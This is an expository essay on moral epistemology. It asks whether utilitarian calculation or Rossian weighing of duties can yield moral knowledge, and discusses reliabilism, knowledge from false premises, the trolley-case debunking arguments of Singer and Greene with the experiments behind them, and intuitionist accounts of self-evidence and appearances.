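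Zangwill compares the search for a single basis of knowledge with the search for a single basis of wrongness, which he also distrusts. His theory of knowledge resembles Ross's list of duties, while Goldman's resembles utilitarianism. Applied to morality, Zangwill's theory would allow two people to know their verdicts for different reasons. Someone who calculates could know hers because it follows from premises she knows, and someone who weighs duties could know hers because long practice has made her sensitive to what matters. This supports pluralism, but Zangwill's view also creates a problem for pluralists who rely on Goldman. If the woman among the cardboard cars lacks knowledge, then a moral method could be right every time without yielding knowledge, so pluralists would need to show more than reliability.

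### True verdicts from a false theory

Suppose that act utilitarianism is false because promises matter in themselves, as Ross thought. Mira has read good arguments for the theory and believes it. She applies it to the injured cyclist and concludes, correctly, that she ought to stop. On Goldman's account her conclusion may be justified, because her starting beliefs only had to be justified, not true. But many philosophers hold that nobody can gain knowledge by inferring something from a false premise, such as Mira's theory.

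Ted Warfield challenged that principle in *Knowledge from Falsehood* (2005). *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge* (Hofmann and Kohl, 2025) gives a simplified version of his best-known example. A woman counts 53 people in a room and concludes that there are fewer than 100. There are actually 52, so her premise is false, but Warfield thinks she knows the conclusion. He contrasts such cases with one in which a man mistakes a toy in the yard for a dog and concludes that there is an animal in the yard. The man is right, but only by luck, because a squirrel is hiding behind the brush.

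Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, accepts that people in Warfield's position can know their conclusions but denies that the false premise gives them this knowledge. He discusses a man who reads 2:58 on his watch and concludes that he is not late for a meeting at seven, when the time is really 2:56. If the man learned that it was not exactly 2:58 but had good reason to think his watch was at least roughly right, he would still know that it was about three o'clock, which is enough to support his conclusion. If he had no such reason, he would lose his justification, and Montminy holds that he would never have known he was on time. It is true that there is a dog or a squirrel in the yard, but the man there doesn't know this, so he has no similar knowledge to support his conclusion.

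Mira passes this test in the case of the cyclist. If she discovered that utilitarianism was false, she would still know that people ought to prevent a serious injury when they would lose only a cup of coffee by doing so. She therefore knows that she ought to stop, though on Montminy's account she does not know it through her theory.

Her theory is less harmless when she applies it to Ross's promise, because it implies that she should break the promise for 1,001 units of good rather than keep it for 1,000. Suppose the man obtained the promise by fraud, so that it does not bind her, but she has no idea of this. Her verdict is true, but she would have no reason to believe it if she gave up utilitarianism. She is right by luck, since the fraud is like the squirrel behind the brush.

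People who weigh duties can also start from a false theory. Someone might believe in a duty to avenge insults alongside all the genuine duties. She could still know that she ought to stop for a stranger who had never insulted anybody. But if the supposed duty of revenge decided her verdict in another case, that verdict could be right only by luck.

Hofmann and Kohl explain the counting example differently. They doubt whether people have the approximate beliefs that this sort of reply relies on, such as that there are about 53 people in the room. They suggest that the woman knows that her count came to 53 and that such counts are seldom wrong by more than about five. From these true premises, she can infer that there are fewer than 100 people. They say something similar about scientific models. Classical mechanics is inaccurate at speeds near that of light, but physicists can learn from it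 if they know how accurate it is at lower speeds.

A utilitarian could treat her theory in the same way. Stopping for the cyclist beats the coffee by 75 units. If Mira knew that the considerations her theory leaves out, such as her promise to her friend, could hardly matter more than 20 units in a case like this, she could safely conclude that she ought to stop. She couldn't draw a conclusion about Ross's promise, where the difference is one unit. This seems a sensible way to use a theory one doesn't fully trust, but physicists found where classical mechanics fails by comparing it with observations. To find where utilitarianism fails, Mira would need another way to tell which of its verdicts are wrong. Weighing duties is an obvious candidate, but if she used it, she would be relying on both methods.

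The dispute about Warfield's examples is still open. Luzzi (2019), in *Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood*, defends them against Montminy and argues that Warfield's critics have to accept significant drawbacks. If Warfield is right, Mira's knowledge about the cyclist may come from the false theory itself. This matters less for the pluralist than it may seem, because Warfield and Montminy agree that the woman counting people can know her conclusion and that the man in the yard does not know his. They disagree about which of her beliefs the woman's knowledge comes from.

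### The clairvoyant

BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, is a problem for anyone who thinks that reliability is enough for knowledge. In a moral version of the example, a man wakes up convinced that he ought to write to a cousin he last saw twenty years ago. He can't think of any reason to write, and he has never had such a conviction before, but it comes from a perfectly reliable power of moral clairvoyance. If reliability is enough, he knows that he ought to write. Internalists object that he has no more reason to trust this conviction than a passing whim.

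Williamson, drawing on work by Jennifer Nagel, replies that the example confuses two situations. Norman's power might work like ordinary eyesight, so that he simply believes what it presents to him. Or he might notice a strange idea about the President, wonder where it came from and accept it after some shaky reasoning. Readers in the middle of a philosophical debate tend to imagine the shaky reasoning. An externalist can agree that a belief based on such reasoning is unjustified, because the reasoning is unreliable.

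The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other replies. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles the processes listed as unreliable, so people call Norman's belief unjustified even when the story stipulates that his power is infallible. Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief not inferred from others is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, and whose workings the believer cannot follow by introspection. Readers naturally assume that Norman acquired his power suddenly, perhaps through a surgeon's prank, in which case his belief fails the condition.

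Goldman's reply explains the reaction to Norman without giving up reliabilism, but it also gives reason to doubt people's reactions to moral methods. Someone brought up to think it callous to do sums about human lives may have put calculating outcomes on her list of bad methods without ever finding out how often it gives the right answer. Lyons's reply concedes that not every reliable process will do. This is only a small problem for the pluralist about weighing duties, because people learn to do that gradually from childhood. Calculation is inference, so Lyons's condition would apply only to the uninferred beliefs about value that the calculation relies on.

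As Ross pointed out, people who make moral judgements by calculation also rely on opinion, because they need it to choose the values they start from. Internalists sometimes find calculation more respectable because people who use it can show their reasoning, but they can show only the steps that follow from those values.

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, hopes to combine reliabilism with the view that a belief is justified only if the believer's evidence supports it. The combined view would probably exclude the man with the cousin, who has no evidence. It need not exclude either of the two methods, because someone who calculates outcomes has evidence for her forecasts, and someone who weighs duties has evidence that she made a promise or that a stranger is hurt.

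### Whether either method is reliable

Goldman's theory is about what follows if a method is reliable, so pluralists still have to show that calculating outcomes or weighing duties is reliable. An astrologer could accept everything Goldman says about justification and be wrong only in thinking that astrology is reliable. McGrath's hypothesis doesn't show that either moral method is reliable, since it concerns how people can gain moral knowledge and does not measure how often any method succeeds.

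Williamson offers a reason to expect that ordinary moral judgements are often true. The word "wrong" gets its meaning partly from how people use it, and he thinks a correct interpretation of moral language should, as far as possible, treat its speakers as expressing knowledge. An interpretation on which people are nearly always mistaken about what is wrong is therefore probably incorrect. But the people whose usage gives "wrong" its meaning sometimes think about consequences and sometimes about duties. Even if most of their judgements are true, one method may produce most of the true judgements and the other most of the mistakes. Both methods could also be unreliable in the unusual cases where they conflict.

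People can't settle the question by examining their own thinking, either. Beddor points out that eyesight is normally reliable but wouldn't be in a world full of mirages, and that people can't usually tell by reflection alone whether their way of forming beliefs is reliable. Reliabilism implies that two people could have exactly the same experiences although only one of them had justified beliefs. Likewise, someone who calculates consequences and someone who weighs duties could be equally careful and sure of their verdicts, yet only one of them might know what she ought to do.

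## The view that calculation is more trustworthy than intuitions about duty

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, and Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist with a doctorate in philosophy, think they can say which of these two people to trust. They argue that psychology and evolutionary biology give people reason to doubt many of their intuitions about duty, but no similar reason to doubt that they should do the most good. Their main evidence is how people react to two imaginary cases.

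In the first case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think she should throw the switch. In the second case, she is standing on a footbridge over the track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large stranger in front of it. Most people think she should not push him, although this too would kill one person and save five.

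Someone who weighs duties might say that the duty not to injure outweighs the duty of beneficence on the footbridge, but she has to explain why it doesn't at the switch. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, while the death on the side track is only a side effect. Judith Jarvis Thomson tested this with a case where the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the person on it stops the trolley from reaching them. Diverting the trolley now uses that person as a means, yet most people still approve. Greene concluded that it might be more useful to ask what causes these reactions than to keep looking for a principle that justifies them.

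### The argument

Philosophers call an argument that the origin of a belief gives reason to distrust it a debunking argument. Some writers have aimed such arguments at all moral beliefs, but Singer and Greene aim theirs at only some. It appears in slightly different forms in Singer (2005), *Ethics and Intuitions*, in Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) and in de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. Its premises are roughly these:

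1. When intuitions about duty conflict with outcome calculation, they usually come from quick emotional responses.
2. People have these responses because of what helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, which has nothing to do with what is right.
3. A belief that comes from a process unconnected with the truth is unjustified, unless the believer has some other support for it.
4. The belief that everyone's welfare matters equally does not come from such a process.

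If all four are true, people should trust the calculation when the two methods conflict.

The first premise is mainly Greene's. He calls a judgement "deontological" if it is the kind that defenders of duties and rights typically make, such as that an act is wrong despite its benefits, and "consequentialist" if it is the kind that people who judge by consequences typically make, such as that it is better to save more lives. These labels describe the verdict, not how anyone reached it. Greene thinks emotion usually produces the deontological verdicts, and that philosophers then invent theories of rights to justify what they already feel. He imagines a friend, Alice, who praises the wit or kindness of the people she has enjoyed dating. Her friends notice that she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. They can reasonably conclude that she is rationalising, without examining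 what she says about wit.

Singer supplies much of the support for the second premise. For most of their history, human beings lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They developed strong emotional responses to such violence. Nobody could kill a person by throwing a railway switch until a couple of centuries ago, which is too recent for evolution to have produced a response to it. Singer concludes that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago.

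Singer explains other duties in a similar way. A monkey that picks parasites off another expects the same service later, and may attack a partner who doesn't return it. He thinks ideas of fairness, loyalty and deserved punishment could have grown out of such exchanges. If so, the argument casts doubt on the duties of gratitude and justice on Ross's list, as well as the duty not to injure.

On Goldman's account of justification, beliefs from unreliable processes are not justified, which supports the third premise. But Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality* that debunking a belief does not show that it is false. Pushing the stranger might be wrong even if evolution is the only reason people think so.

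The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because utilitarians need intuitions too. Singer admits that the judgement that five deaths are worse than one may be an intuition. He suggests that it is a rational intuition, similar to an axiom proposed by the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that the good of any one individual matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other. Singer doubts that natural selection could have produced this axiom, because it favours concern for relatives and for partners who reciprocate, and gave people no general love of strangers.

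Sidgwick also thought it reasonable for each person to pursue only her own good, and he never reconciled this egoism with his axiom. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains the appeal of egoism but not that of impartiality, and that this resolves the conflict in favour of impartiality.

### The experiments

In 2001 Greene and his colleagues published two brain-imaging experiments, each with nine participants, who answered 60 practical dilemmas while lying in a scanner. Some were "personal" moral dilemmas like the footbridge, some were "impersonal" ones like the switch, and others were not about morality. Personal dilemmas produced relatively more activity in areas associated with emotion, including the posterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. Impersonal ones produced relatively more in areas associated with reasoning and working memory.

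The team also measured how long people took to answer. People who approved of a personal harm took longer than those who disapproved, but in impersonal dilemmas both groups took about equally long. Greene inferred that people who approved of pushing the stranger had to overcome an emotional response against it first. Singer relied on this result when he suggested that reasoning can correct an initial intuition.

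It turned out to be a weak result. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the times in 2009 and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas that nearly everyone rejected quickly. Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose 100 people consider whether a teenager may kill her unwanted newborn, and all of them say no after 3 seconds. They then consider a harder dilemma, in which 50 say yes and 50 say no, all after 8 seconds. The average time for a yes is 8 seconds, but the average for a no is

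(100 × 3 + 50 × 8) ÷ 150 ≈ 4.7 seconds.

Approval appears to take much longer than disapproval, but it took no longer in the only dilemma where people disagreed. Greene accepted that the reanalysis had overturned his interpretation of the response times, but he did not accept that it had refuted his theory.

A second imaging study, in 2004, avoided part of this problem by comparing different answers to difficult dilemmas. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill everyone they find, and a parent can keep the soldiers from hearing a crying baby only by smothering it. People who accepted this kind of harm showed more activity in brain areas associated with reasoning and self-control than people who rejected it. That fits Greene's theory, but these areas are active in many kinds of difficult thinking, so the people who accepted the harm might have been adding up lives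 or struggling to accept an answer that horrified them.

In 2008 Greene and his colleagues tested the theory more directly by making reasoning harder. They gave about 80 people difficult personal dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen. Some of the time, the participants had to press a button whenever they saw a 5. The task slowed their utilitarian judgements by about three quarters of a second and did not slow their other judgements, as Greene had predicted. But it did not make utilitarian judgements less common. If people needed careful reasoning to reach those judgements, the distraction should presumably have stopped some of them from doing so.

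Later work has given this part of the theory little support. In 2024 Paul Rehren combined 68 results from experiments with about 14,000 participants in all. The experimenters had distracted, tired or hurried people, or encouraged them to rely on intuition or reflection. On average, people were slightly more utilitarian in conditions that favoured reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

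In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the claim that utilitarian verdicts come from correcting an intuition. In four experiments, people answered a dilemma quickly while remembering a pattern, then answered again after thinking for as long as they liked. If the claim were right, people whose second answer was utilitarian should usually have given the opposite answer first. But more than 70 per cent of the utilitarian second answers matched the first. Some people apparently have a quick intuition in favour of saving the greater number. Greene's division between emotional duty and reasoned calculation is therefore too simple, although the experiments do not show where the quick utilitarian intuition comes from. It might come from past reasoning that has become a habit.

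Another of Greene's claims has held up better. In 2022, a large international team, again led by Bago, reported on a study of trolley cases in 45 countries. In every cultural region they studied, people were less willing to accept a death if the agent had to use physical force on the victim. The use of physical force does seem to affect people's judgements, whether or not it matters morally.

Trolley cases also leave out much of utilitarianism. Guy Kahane and colleagues argued in 2018 that utilitarian thinking has two components: willingness to harm some people for the greater good, and impartial concern for everyone's welfare. They developed a questionnaire to measure each component and found that the two were only weakly related among ordinary people. Willingness to harm was associated with mild psychopathic traits, while impartial concern was associated with empathy and religious belief.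 In a sample of moral philosophers, however, the two components were closely associated. A person who would push the stranger may therefore have no particular wish to help strangers in other situations. We can learn little from such people's reactions about where impartial concern comes from, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

### From causes to truth

Even if future experiments confirmed everything Greene says about emotion, it would take a further step to show that the emotional verdicts are unreliable. Two of the studies he cites illustrate the difficulty.

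In the first study, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein gave participants $10 each, then took it back from some of them at random. Those who kept their money could share it with someone who had lost theirs and whom they knew only by a number. Participants who drew the number before deciding how much to share gave 60 per cent more on average than those who knew they would draw it afterwards. They learned nothing about the recipient from the number, so the difference would be arbitrary on almost any moral theory.

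In the second, Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people whether a company should pay a fine after one of its vaccines had killed a child. In one version, a fine would lead the company to make a safer vaccine, and in another, to stop making the vaccine, which would do more harm than good. Most people thought the fine should be the same in both. A utilitarian will call this a serious mistake, but someone who thinks punishment should depend on what the wrongdoer deserves may think they were right to ignore the effects. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, because both sides accept its result.

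In an influential 2009 objection, Selim Berker argued that some versions of Greene's argument wrongly infer that a response is unreliable from the fact that it is emotional or evolved. Fear of a snarling dog is both, but the dog usually is dangerous. In the better version, intuitions about duty are unreliable because they respond to features that don't matter morally, such as whether the agent touches the victim. But brain scans can't show that touching is morally irrelevant. That takes a moral judgement, and anyone who has made it can reject the distinction between the switch and the footbridge without the scans.

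Berker also doubted that closeness explains the pattern of intuitions. He discussed a case of Frances Kamm's in which five people are on a large turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the turntable round, but the turntable will then strike and kill a bystander. Pushing it seems as close and physical as the acts in many of Greene's personal dilemmas, yet many people think it permissible. Greene concedes that it is "no simple matter" to say what makes a dilemma personal. If people are responding to some other factor, such as whether the agent uses the victim as a tool, that factor is less obviously irrelevant.

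Singer and Greene can accept that their argument needs a moral premise. Singer says that the brain data alone cannot prove any moral view right or wrong. They can reply that science is still useful, because people often don't know what they are responding to. Alice might be embarrassed to learn about her preference for tall people, since she agrees that height has nothing to do with wit. Someone who defends the footbridge verdict by talking about rights may also be surprised to learn how much her verdict depends on physical force, and may agree that force in itself shouldn't matter so much. The experiment then gives her a reason, based on her own moral views, to reconsider. It gives no such reason to someone who learns the same fact and still thinks it is worse to kill a person by laying hands on him.

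In 2016 Regina Rini extended the objection to all arguments that use psychology to debunk particular moral judgements. Each such argument relies on a judgement that some psychological cause is morally irrelevant. But that judgement has psychological causes too, and a critic can ask whether those causes are morally relevant. Any answer will be another moral judgement with its own causes, so the questioning could go on for ever. If the debunker stops at a judgement she simply trusts, her opponent may ask why he can't simply trust his intuition about the footbridge.

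Rini's argument is powerful against anyone who wants to examine the causes of every moral judgement before trusting any. It is weaker against someone who trusts her moral judgements until she finds a particular reason not to. She can rely on her confidence that a victim's number is irrelevant when she criticises how people share their money. But her opponents can also start from judgements they are confident in, including some about duties.

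Even a successful debunking of intuitions would not show that calculation is reliable. Suppose that intuitions about footbridge cases are no better than coin tosses. If calculation is right 85 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the tosses, it will be right in 85 per cent of the cases where the two disagree. If it is right 50 per cent of the time, it will be right in half of those cases. Discrediting intuitions does not make calculation more accurate, so anyone who relies on calculation still needs evidence that it works.

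### Unfamiliar problems

Greene later gave an argument that doesn't depend on calling any particular feature irrelevant. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for ordinary portraits and landscapes, but they are inflexible. Manual mode is slow but flexible. In moral judgement, gut reactions are the automatic settings and explicit reasoning is the manual mode. Greene says good moral judgement requires both.

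Greene developed the comparison in an article with the same main title (2014). An automatic response can be good only if it has been shaped to suit the problem, whether by evolution, a culture's trial and error, or a person's learning from her own mistakes. When people face a problem without such preparation, their gut reactions would be reliable only by what he calls a cognitive miracle. He therefore advises people to rely less on those reactions and more on reasoning for unfamiliar problems. In the abstract of *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, he adds that a deeper understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism over other kinds of moral theory.

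The argument is fairly favourable to everyday intuitions about duty. Mira, for example, has made and kept promises since childhood and has seen how people react when someone breaks one. On Greene's advice, she should probably trust her sense that she ought to help her friend move house. Freiman goes further in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*. He grants for the sake of argument that utilitarian reasoning is the better guide to the correct moral standard, but argues that recent psychology helps to vindicate intuition as a way for utilitarians to decide what to do in their personal lives. Peter Railton is more optimistic still. As Greene describes his view, intuition can be flexible and intelligent because it reflects a lifetime of experience. If so, some intuitions may also be good guides to new problems, as an experienced doctor's sometimes are to a disease she has not seen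 before.

It is not always clear which problems are unfamiliar. Singer explains the reaction to the footbridge case by saying that pushing people to their deaths is the sort of thing that happened throughout human evolution. On that account, the footbridge looks like the familiar case and the railway switch like the new one, so people should distrust their reaction to the switch. Greene could reply that pushing is familiar but pushing somebody to save five others is not. That seems reasonable, but then whether a case is familiar depends on how one describes it, which is a version of the generality problem. Greene also suggests treating persistent disagreement as a sign that a problem is unfamiliar. Yet Ross and the utilitarians disagree about promises, which are very familiar.

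Calculation may also be unreliable on new problems. In a conversation published by Edge, an online science magazine, Greene says that people using manual mode have to know what they are doing and can make mistakes. Someone deciding how to regulate a new technology may have neither a useful gut reaction to it nor good forecasts. Suppose that intuition is right 90 per cent of the time on familiar problems and 50 per cent on unfamiliar ones, and that calculation is right 80 per cent of the time on familiar problems and 55 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Greene would be right to recommend calculation for the unfamiliar problems, but it would still be wrong 45 times in 100, which is too often for the person using it to know what she ought to do.

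### Whether impartial concern passes the same test

De Lazari-Radek and Singer claim more than a slight advantage for impartiality. They think that reason can establish it as an objective truth, and that evolution can explain people's special concern for themselves and their families but cannot explain away impartiality. Kahane suspects that confident claims about what evolution can and cannot explain tend to match the moral views of the people who make them. He also notes that pure egoism would have been a poor strategy in the small communities where humans evolved, so evolution may explain why most people reject egoism. But in his main objection he grants everything de Lazari-Radek and Singer say about the origins of partiality and impartiality.

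Sidgwick's axiom requires Mira to count the cyclist's good equally with her own, but it does not specify what is good for either of them. Before she can assign 100 units to avoiding his injury, she has to believe that pain and disability are bad, and the belief that pain is bad is about as easy to explain by evolution as any moral belief. Kahane quotes Sharon Street's observation that an animal which enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit special concern for one's own children, it seems enough to discredit the belief that suffering is bad. Impartiality would then survive, but Mira would have no credible beliefs about what is good or bad on which to base her calculation.

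De Lazari-Radek and Singer saw this problem and replied that if evolution can explain every theory of welfare, it gives no reason to prefer one theory over another, and none of them need be false. Kahane answers by comparing this to a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great at all, rather than return to their old disagreement on the ground that all their views are equally tainted.

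Some theories of welfare might escape evolutionary debunking, because evolution is unlikely to have favoured belief in them. Kahane mentions the view that the best life is one of ascetic contemplation, and the view that it is one of celibate communion with God. A utilitarian could impartially maximise either of these, but Singer would be unlikely to welcome that result.

Singer could reply that people can see by reflection that suffering is bad, even if evolution also inclined them to believe it. Kahane thinks this may well be true. However, parents can say the same about their special duties to their children, and Ross could say it about promises. If Singer answers that these convictions are only a product of evolution, they can say that about his conviction too. Saying that everybody can feel how bad pain is does not obviously help either. Kahane distinguishes knowing what pain feels like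 from knowing that it is bad, and an evolutionary explanation threatens only the second.

Kahane's dilemma is a serious problem for selective debunking, but it does not support weighing duties over calculation. People who weigh duties also believe that suffering is bad, since otherwise Ross's duties of beneficence and non-maleficence would have little point. An evolutionary argument strong enough to discredit that belief would undermine both methods. Crisp (2025), in another article called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, still finds utilitarian reasons more stable than egoistic ones under this kind of examination, though he is more sceptical overall.

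Greene is more cautious than Singer about which moral judgements survive debunking. He asks whether people should feel uneasy about loving their own children more than others if science can explain that love by shared genes, and he doesn't claim to know where debunking should stop. He also says consequentialist principles are not true, although he thinks they are the best available standard for public decisions. On his view, a person who calculates correctly may have made the best decision available without discovering a moral truth. Singer hopes to separate the moral judgements that have a rational basis from those that people owe to evolution and culture, because he thinks the only alternative is moral scepticism.

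## The view that moral knowledge starts from intuitions

Singer admits that his own starting point, the axiom that everyone's good matters equally, may be an intuition. Mira's belief that the cyclist's pain is bad looks like one too, since she didn't work it out from anything. Intuitionists think all moral knowledge starts from truths that people know without inferring them from other beliefs. On their view, both calculating outcomes and weighing duties have to start from these truths. Intuitionists disagree about which truths these are and how people know them.

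### What a calculation takes for granted

A calculator needs values that she can't get by calculating, and she also needs the principle that the right act is the one that produces the most good. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the chapter of *The Right and the Good* that contains his list of duties, Ross considers three ways she might know this principle.

A consequentialist might find it self-evident, as Moore did, that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Ross replied that it would then have to be self-evident that a person should break a promise worth 1,000 units of good to produce 1,001 units for someone else, and he thought it wasn't. She might deduce the principle from something more basic, but Ross knew of nobody who had tried. Or she might support it by observation, checking whether a large number of acts that people judge to be right each had better consequences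 than any alternative. She would have to trace those consequences into an unending future for the result to be conclusive, and Ross thought nobody had carried out even the limited version that was possible.

Even a completed survey would be an odd way to defend calculation. The investigator would need a list of right acts, and she couldn't draw it up by calculating, because calculation is the method she is testing. She would have to use verdicts that people had reached in some other way. A defender of calculation does better to say she can simply see that people ought to produce as much good as they can. But then she is relying on an intuition, and Ross can likewise say he simply sees that people ought to keep their promises.

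### Self-evident but not obvious

Ross called a claim self-evident if it needs no proof or evidence beyond itself, even if not everyone finds it obvious. A child discovers that two matches and two more make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and only later sees that two and two must always make four. Ross thought people learn the principles of duty in the same way. They see that one promise counts in favour of doing what was promised, then that another does, and when they are mature enough to think in general terms, they see that any promise does. He held that people who trust their reason in mathematics have no justification for distrusting it in ethics.

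He also noted that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its area, whereas an act that keeps a promise may also injure someone, so no general description of an act guarantees that it is right. He therefore thought that the principles were certain but that verdicts about particular acts were only probable.

Ross asked anyone who says that producing good is the only duty to consider whether she can really stop believing that promises are binding. He had made "a very genuine attempt" to give up that belief and failed. This test shows how firmly someone holds a belief, which is not quite the same as whether it is true, since people also fail to give up prejudices. But a utilitarian who cannot doubt that suffering is bad is in much the same position.

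Older accounts of self-evidence had trouble explaining disagreement. John Locke wrote that anyone who understands the terms of a self-evident claim will assent to it. Yet Moore and Sidgwick understood what Ross's principles mean, and both denied that promises bind independently of the good they do. In *Intuition and Its Place in Ethics*, Audi (2015) tries to show how someone can hold that moral principles are self-evident without being dogmatic, and how rational people can disagree about them. On his account, an adequate understanding of a self-evident truth is enough to justify believing it, and anyone who believes it on that basis knows it, but someone can also understand it adequately without believing it.

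Audi's example is the claim that a woman can give birth to her own grandchild. Many people at first think this is impossible. Then they remember Oedipus, who had children with his mother, so that she was both their mother and their father's mother. People can see this without investigating any actual family, though it may take a minute's thought. Adequate understanding therefore requires more than knowing what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* describes two other ways in which Audi relaxes the older view. A person can know a self-evident principle without having the concept of self-evidence, so people who aren't philosophers can know that promises count. A self-evident principle may also have a proof, though nobody needs the proof to know it.

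Many obvious moral truths are not self-evident in this sense. In *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Bedke repeats McGrath's example that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Someone who has never heard what smoking does to people could understand this claim completely and have no reason to believe it.

In *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, Stratton-Lake (2016) rejects Audi's account, which he had accepted for some time. If you ask somebody why she believes that promises count, "because I understand it" is a very strange answer. He thinks this is because understanding a claim is usually no evidence that it is true. One exception is a claim like "a vixen is a female", which is true because of what the words mean, so a person who understands it grasps what makes it true. But "promises count" does not seem to be true by definition, and a utilitarian who denies it is not confused about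 the word "promise".

According to Bedke, Audi later suggested that someone who adequately understands a self-evident claim directly grasps the concepts and relations that help to make it true, and that this tends to produce an intuition, which can justify the belief. This answers the objection only if people have that ability, and it makes the justification depend mostly on the intuition. Another critical chapter, *Reflections on Reflection in Robert Audi's Moral Intuitionism*, asks whether the reflection Audi recommends is itself a kind of inference. If Mira has to think through several broken promises before she accepts that promises count, it is hard to tell whether she has grasped a truth directly or inferred it from examples.

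### Trusting how things seem

Stratton-Lake thinks intuitionists should stop relying on self-evidence and treat intuitions as appearances, mainly because people still have intuitions they don't believe. It seems to him that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, though he knows there aren't. It also seems to him that if someone may do something, others wrong that person, at least to some extent, by trying to stop them. He rejects this too, because a footballer may try to score and defenders do nothing wrong by trying to prevent it. Similarly, a stick in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight. If intuitions are appearances, they can also give people reasons for their beliefs, which a belief could hardly do for itself.

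Michael Huemer builds his theory of justification on phenomenal conservatism, the principle that people are justified in assuming that things are the way they seem until they have specific grounds for doubt. He defends it in *Moral Knowledge*, an essay based on his book *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). The principle covers what people see, what they seem to remember, and their intuitions. Huemer says someone has an intuition when a claim seems true to them as they consider it by itself, without deriving it from anything else. His examples include the claims that it is permissible to turn the trolley at the switch, and that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

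Critics say that people need a reason to trust their intuitions before relying on them. Huemer answers that if every appearance needed support before anyone could trust it, that support would need support as well, and nobody would be justified in believing anything. Critics also object that people can check an intuition only against other intuitions. Huemer agrees, but points out that people can check a memory only by relying on other memories. He thinks moral inquiry starts from intuitions, but because they can be wrong, people then have to look for contradictions and biases among them.

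This principle is permissive. If it seems to Singer that everyone's good matters equally, and to Ross that a promise binds independently of its effects, each is initially justified in believing so. That may be right, but knowledge requires truth as well as justification. Bedke points out that the principle would justify the beliefs of people whom an evil demon was systematically deceiving. An externalist will therefore want to require that the appearances also come from a reliable source. The man who wakes up convinced that he ought to write to his cousin also has some initial justification under Huemer's principle, although he could lose it by reflecting that he has never had such a conviction before.

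Much then depends on what counts as a specific ground for doubt. Huemer himself has argued, in work Bedke describes, that culture, evolution, self-interest and strong emotion distort many moral intuitions, and that people tend to overgeneralise when they consider abstract ones. He puts more trust in formal intuitions, such as the one about the three outcomes, but these have no bearing on whether to keep a promise. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong is more pessimistic. He compares relying on an intuition that other people don't share to reading one thermometer from a box of a hundred when some are known to be faulty. A sensible person would look for confirmation first, and he concludes that anyone who knows about these distortions must infer her moral beliefs from something else for them to be justified. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow reply that she could instead check that this thermometer is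 not one of the faulty ones. She would then be trusting the original reading, and the check would only have removed a reason to doubt it.

### The regress argument

Williamson also thinks that some moral verdicts do not come from inference, but he avoids the word "intuition". Suppose someone reads reliable reports that Alex has been poisoned and judges that the poisoning was wrong. She might equally judge that it was premeditated. In both cases she applies a new word on the basis of her evidence without reasoning step by step, and nobody supposes that she needs a special faculty to recognise premeditation. People can also recognise types of furniture and weather, and tell hasty actions from leisurely ones or rude remarks from polite ones. Williamson says that attributing all this to "intuition" only obscures what kind of pattern recognition is involved.

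Williamson's opponents think that the moral judgement must come from an argument with a hidden general premise. On their view, people reason that poisoning Alex had some feature D, which can be described without moral words, that whatever has D is wrong, and therefore that poisoning Alex was wrong. Williamson doubts that people's minds work like this, since nobody notices making the deduction. People are also usually surer of the conclusion than of the general premise. If D is simple enough for ordinary people to know about, the premise will have exceptions (poisoning Hitler in 1939, for example, would not have been wrong), but these exceptions give no reason to doubt that poisoning Alex was wrong.

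His main objection is that the account cannot explain how anybody starts. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that every verdict that some act is wrong comes from a general premise of the form "whatever is D is wrong".
2. People are not born knowing such premises, and nobody taught them a complete list as children, so they need some way to find out that a premise is true.
3. The basic way to check a claim about whatever is D is to suppose that some unspecified act is D and then judge, on that supposition, whether it is wrong.
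4. That judgement is itself a verdict that an act is wrong, although the person makes it in imagination.
5. Deriving the premise from a more basic principle only moves the problem to that principle. Generalising from examples requires verdicts about the examples.
6. Every verdict would therefore depend on an earlier one, and nobody could ever have reached the first.

So some verdicts must come from something other than inference. Williamson thinks they come from a recognitional capacity like the one people have for faces. This does not start another regress. The brain processes behind face recognition are complicated, but none of them requires the face to have been recognised already. Williamson assumes the same is true of the processes behind recognising wrongness.

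The calculator may reply that her principle is true by definition, because "right" just means "producing the most good". She could then know it without judging any case, as she knows that vixens are female. Ross thought that nobody, on reflection, means this by "right", and Moore agreed. If the principle isn't true by definition, she must accept step 3. When she considers her principle, she imagines an act that produces less good than it could have, and it strikes her as wrong.

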